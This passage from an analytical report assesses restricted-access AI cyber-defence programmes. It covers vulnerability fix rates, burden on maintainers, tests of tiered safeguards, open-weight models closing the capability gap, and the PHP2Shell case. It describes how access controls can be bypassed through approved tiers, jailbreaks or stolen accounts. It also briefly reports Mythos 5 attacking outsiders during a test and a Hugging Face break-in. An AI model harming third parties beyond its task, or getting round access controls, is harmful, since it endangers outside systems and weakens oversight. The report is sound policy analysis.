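| Marked as duplicates | – | 2 | about 1,650 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck writes that the ledger's November totals, 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, look like "a staggering failure". In the eight weeks before 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

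The fix rate depends on which flaws are counted. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but most of those findings are unconfirmed. The fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 flaws that Anthropic had verified by October. Maintainers also can't fix a flaw before someone reports it to them. They had fixed 6% of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early June.

The ledger probably misses some fixes too. In September, VulnCheck could find only about half of the 421 fixes that Anthropic said maintainers had made. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that outsiders can see only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco repairs its own software without announcing it, the ledger doesn't show the fix. Companies with paid security teams probably fix flaws faster than volunteers do, so the ledger likely understates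 what Glasswing has achieved, but outsiders can't check by how much.

Anthropic said in October that risk had not yet fallen enough. This is consistent with finding more than 130,000 flaws, because finding a flaw does not make it less dangerous.

### Why repair limits the benefit

OpenAI says the same of its own programme: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and persuade users to install it. A better model speeds up the search for flaws far more than it speeds up these later steps. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports to handle in the same limited time.

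The burden on maintainers is heavier when the reports are wrong. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but that rate can only describe findings that somebody has checked. By May, Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have published the results of 34 reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. If each assessment took two hours, they spent about eight hours per confirmed flaw. Curl is only one project, and after decades of scrutiny it may have few flaws left to find.

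A patch can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from public flaws that only some users have patched. If a million servers run a program and 60% of them update in the first month, 400,000 are still vulnerable after that month, and attackers can learn from the patch how to attack them.

AI can also write patches, though The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that these patches can introduce new security risks. AI patching works best where one person controls the whole system. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes asking the public GPT‑5.6 Sol to examine a personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. A hospital couldn't move that fast, because it has to test each change and some of its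 software belongs to suppliers. Brockman didn't need restricted access, so the obstacle for many small sites is that nobody has asked a model to check them.

### Whether attackers get the restricted models

The restrictions do block requests from users without approval. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt when the user had no approval. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

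The controls depend almost entirely on keeping people who would misuse the model out of the Red Team tier, because the filters don't hinder them once they have access. The test doesn't cover people who jailbreak the model or steal an approved account.

In the clearest known failure, an online group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though reportedly not to attack anyone. The best-documented attacks by trusted users, the break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders during the AI Security Institute's test, were accidents. This damage came from giving trusted organisations models with fewer safeguards, so a fair assessment has to subtract it from the benefits.

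Deliberate misuse by approved users is harder to assess. A developer usually learns of it first and may not publish it, so a lack of public cases wouldn't show that it is rare. The closest available figure is in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, and the period ended before any Glasswing partner had Mythos Preview. The figure could serve as a baseline for later years if Anthropic also published its total number of accounts.

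The National Cyber Security Centre has found that many attackers manage with free tools and cheap models. Access programmes can only affect attacks that need better ones.

### How long the head start lasts

A restriction loses most of its value when anyone can download an equally good model. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In its tests, GLM‑5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed like a closed model from February on narrow tasks and like one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the newer GLM‑5.3 is six to seven months behind.

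The gap seems to have held since then. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test in July, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed well below the newest closed models. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, it matches Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

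If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT‑6.2 Astra should arrive between March and June 2027. Criminals would still need a good harness and hardware to run the model, which might delay them further. Stealing GPT‑6.2 Astra or finding a reliable jailbreak for it would give them the capability sooner.

A rough formula shows how repair speed and the lag interact. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of L months, and each flaw takes R months to go from discovery to an installed fix. If R is shorter than L, then

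share of flaws fixed before the head start ends = 1 − R / L

| Time to repair (R) | 4-month head start | 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 86% |
| 3 months | 25% | 57% |
| 6 months | 0% | 14% |

Only the ratio of R to L matters, so halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the head start. Developers have little control over how quickly rivals publish their models, but they can pay for repairs. The usual 90-day disclosure deadline, which Anthropic cites as one reason public results lag behind its findings, corresponds to the middle row. The formula assumes that attackers have no access to the capability until the head start ends and full access the next day. This is too simple, but a gradual change wouldn't alter the main point.

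Anthropic hopes the work will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. Restriction gives them only a temporary head start, but a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. A few months of restriction could therefore help a lot if owners use the time to fix old software, but very little if the findings go unaddressed.

Each restriction should have a review date tied to independent tests of open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are a good reason to reconsider which of Mythos 5's capabilities still need approval. They don't justify removing every control, because three ranges don't cover everything Mythos 5 can do, and amateurs can use a hosted model more easily than one they have to run on their own machines.

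### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers suspected it had a flaw but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, reports that researchers from OpenAI, the security firm Calif and elsewhere later used OpenAI's models to find a way. Their work revealed two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

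Details reportedly leaked before the planned announcement, and the PHP Foundation released emergency patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches. Within a day of the patches, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

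According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, no successful attack on a real organisation had been publicly reported by 26 October. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins to decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement two days later. The situation may have worsened after that. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers" in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

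*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, this is the outcome supporters of access programmes hope for, in which defenders with strong models find a dangerous flaw first and it is fixed before much harm is done.

But other explanations fit the same facts. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. That difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the security firm Trail of Bits says it has a reliable exploit, which it has kept private. Administrators may have patched quickly after the alarm, and Japanese banks took services offline. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed. Even if AI did put defenders ahead of attackers, a model open to the public might have found the flaws too, in which case the restrictions made no difference.

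It is also only one case, and we know about it because defenders found the flaws first. If criminals had found them and used them quietly, the case might never have become public, or it might have looked like an ordinary series of break-ins. A fair test would count those cases too.

Developers knew of the suspected flaw for two years, but it seems to have taken a working attack to get the flaw fixed urgently. That is a good argument for letting more researchers develop exploits under supervision, which Anthropic's Defense Access doesn't allow.

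### The missing comparison

The evidence mainly lacks an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. VulnCheck found that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would produce the same low number, because owners would fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

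The number of duplicate findings is a better clue. Anthropic's ledger now lists about 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, although some of it may come from late bookkeeping. If VulnCheck is right, other people can find these flaws without Anthropic's help, so attackers may be able to as well.

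Developers could measure how much a restricted model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, which the rule for granting access depends on. They could take 200 flaws that the model found and owners have since fixed, and give the old code to the best public and open-weight models. If those models found 150 of the flaws, the restricted model would have added little. Repeating the test every three months would show how fast its advantage was shrinking.

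The backlog of applications for Red Team Access makes it possible to test experimentally whether access helps defenders. Anthropic could admit some qualified applicants in random order and compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups fix before the late group gets access. Comparing break-ins would be much harder. If 5% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in over the period and access halved that rate, the experiment would need about 900 organisations in each group to detect the difference reliably. Applicants already have to wait, which weakens the objection that delaying them at random is unfair.

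The release of an open-weight model creates a rough natural experiment, which is useful because nobody can assign attackers to groups with and without access. If attacks on well-defended networks rise in the months after November 2026, that would suggest that restrictions had been keeping attackers from the kind of capability Kimi K3.1 Pro now offers. If attacks don't rise, either attackers didn't need that capability or they are slow to adopt new tools. Many other things will change in those months, so investigators would also need to identify which model the attackers used.

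### Measures that a programme could publish

Developers already have most of the data for four useful measures, and an outside auditor could check them:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse per approved account | Confirmed cases for every 1,000 accounts per year, in each tier | Poor monitoring also produces a low figure |
| Time to suspension | Median and longest time from the first harmful action to the loss of access | It leaves out users whom nobody caught |
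| Share of findings fixed | Of the serious flaws reported in a given month, the share fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days | A released fix protects only the users who install it |
| Defenders' lead | Months from a group's first access to the release of an open-weight model that does equally well in independent tests | Tests may leave out skills that attackers need |

A year with no detected misuse would not prove that the misuse rate is zero. If OpenAI caught none of its 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces misusing their access in a year, the true rate could still be up to about 0.15%, or three in 2,000, even if its monitoring never missed a case. If the monitoring caught only half of all cases, the true rate could be up to about 0.3%.

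Time to suspension should be measured from the first harmful action, because the harm to the victim starts then, regardless of when the developer notices. An audit of the developer's reviewers would still need the time from the first flag to suspension, so it makes sense to publish both figures.

Between September and November, the share of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger fell from 0.8% to 0.6%, even though the number of fixes rose, because Anthropic added new findings so quickly. Grouping findings by the month in which maintainers received them would prevent a burst of new reports from hiding progress on old ones.

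The defenders' lead should be published separately for each kind of user. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 in late June had it for about four months before an open-weight model matched it. Independent researchers got access only on 6 October, so their lead over an open-weight model as good as Mythos 5 was about four to eight weeks, although they also got the newer Mythos 5.1. French hospitals and small water utilities may have had no lead at all.
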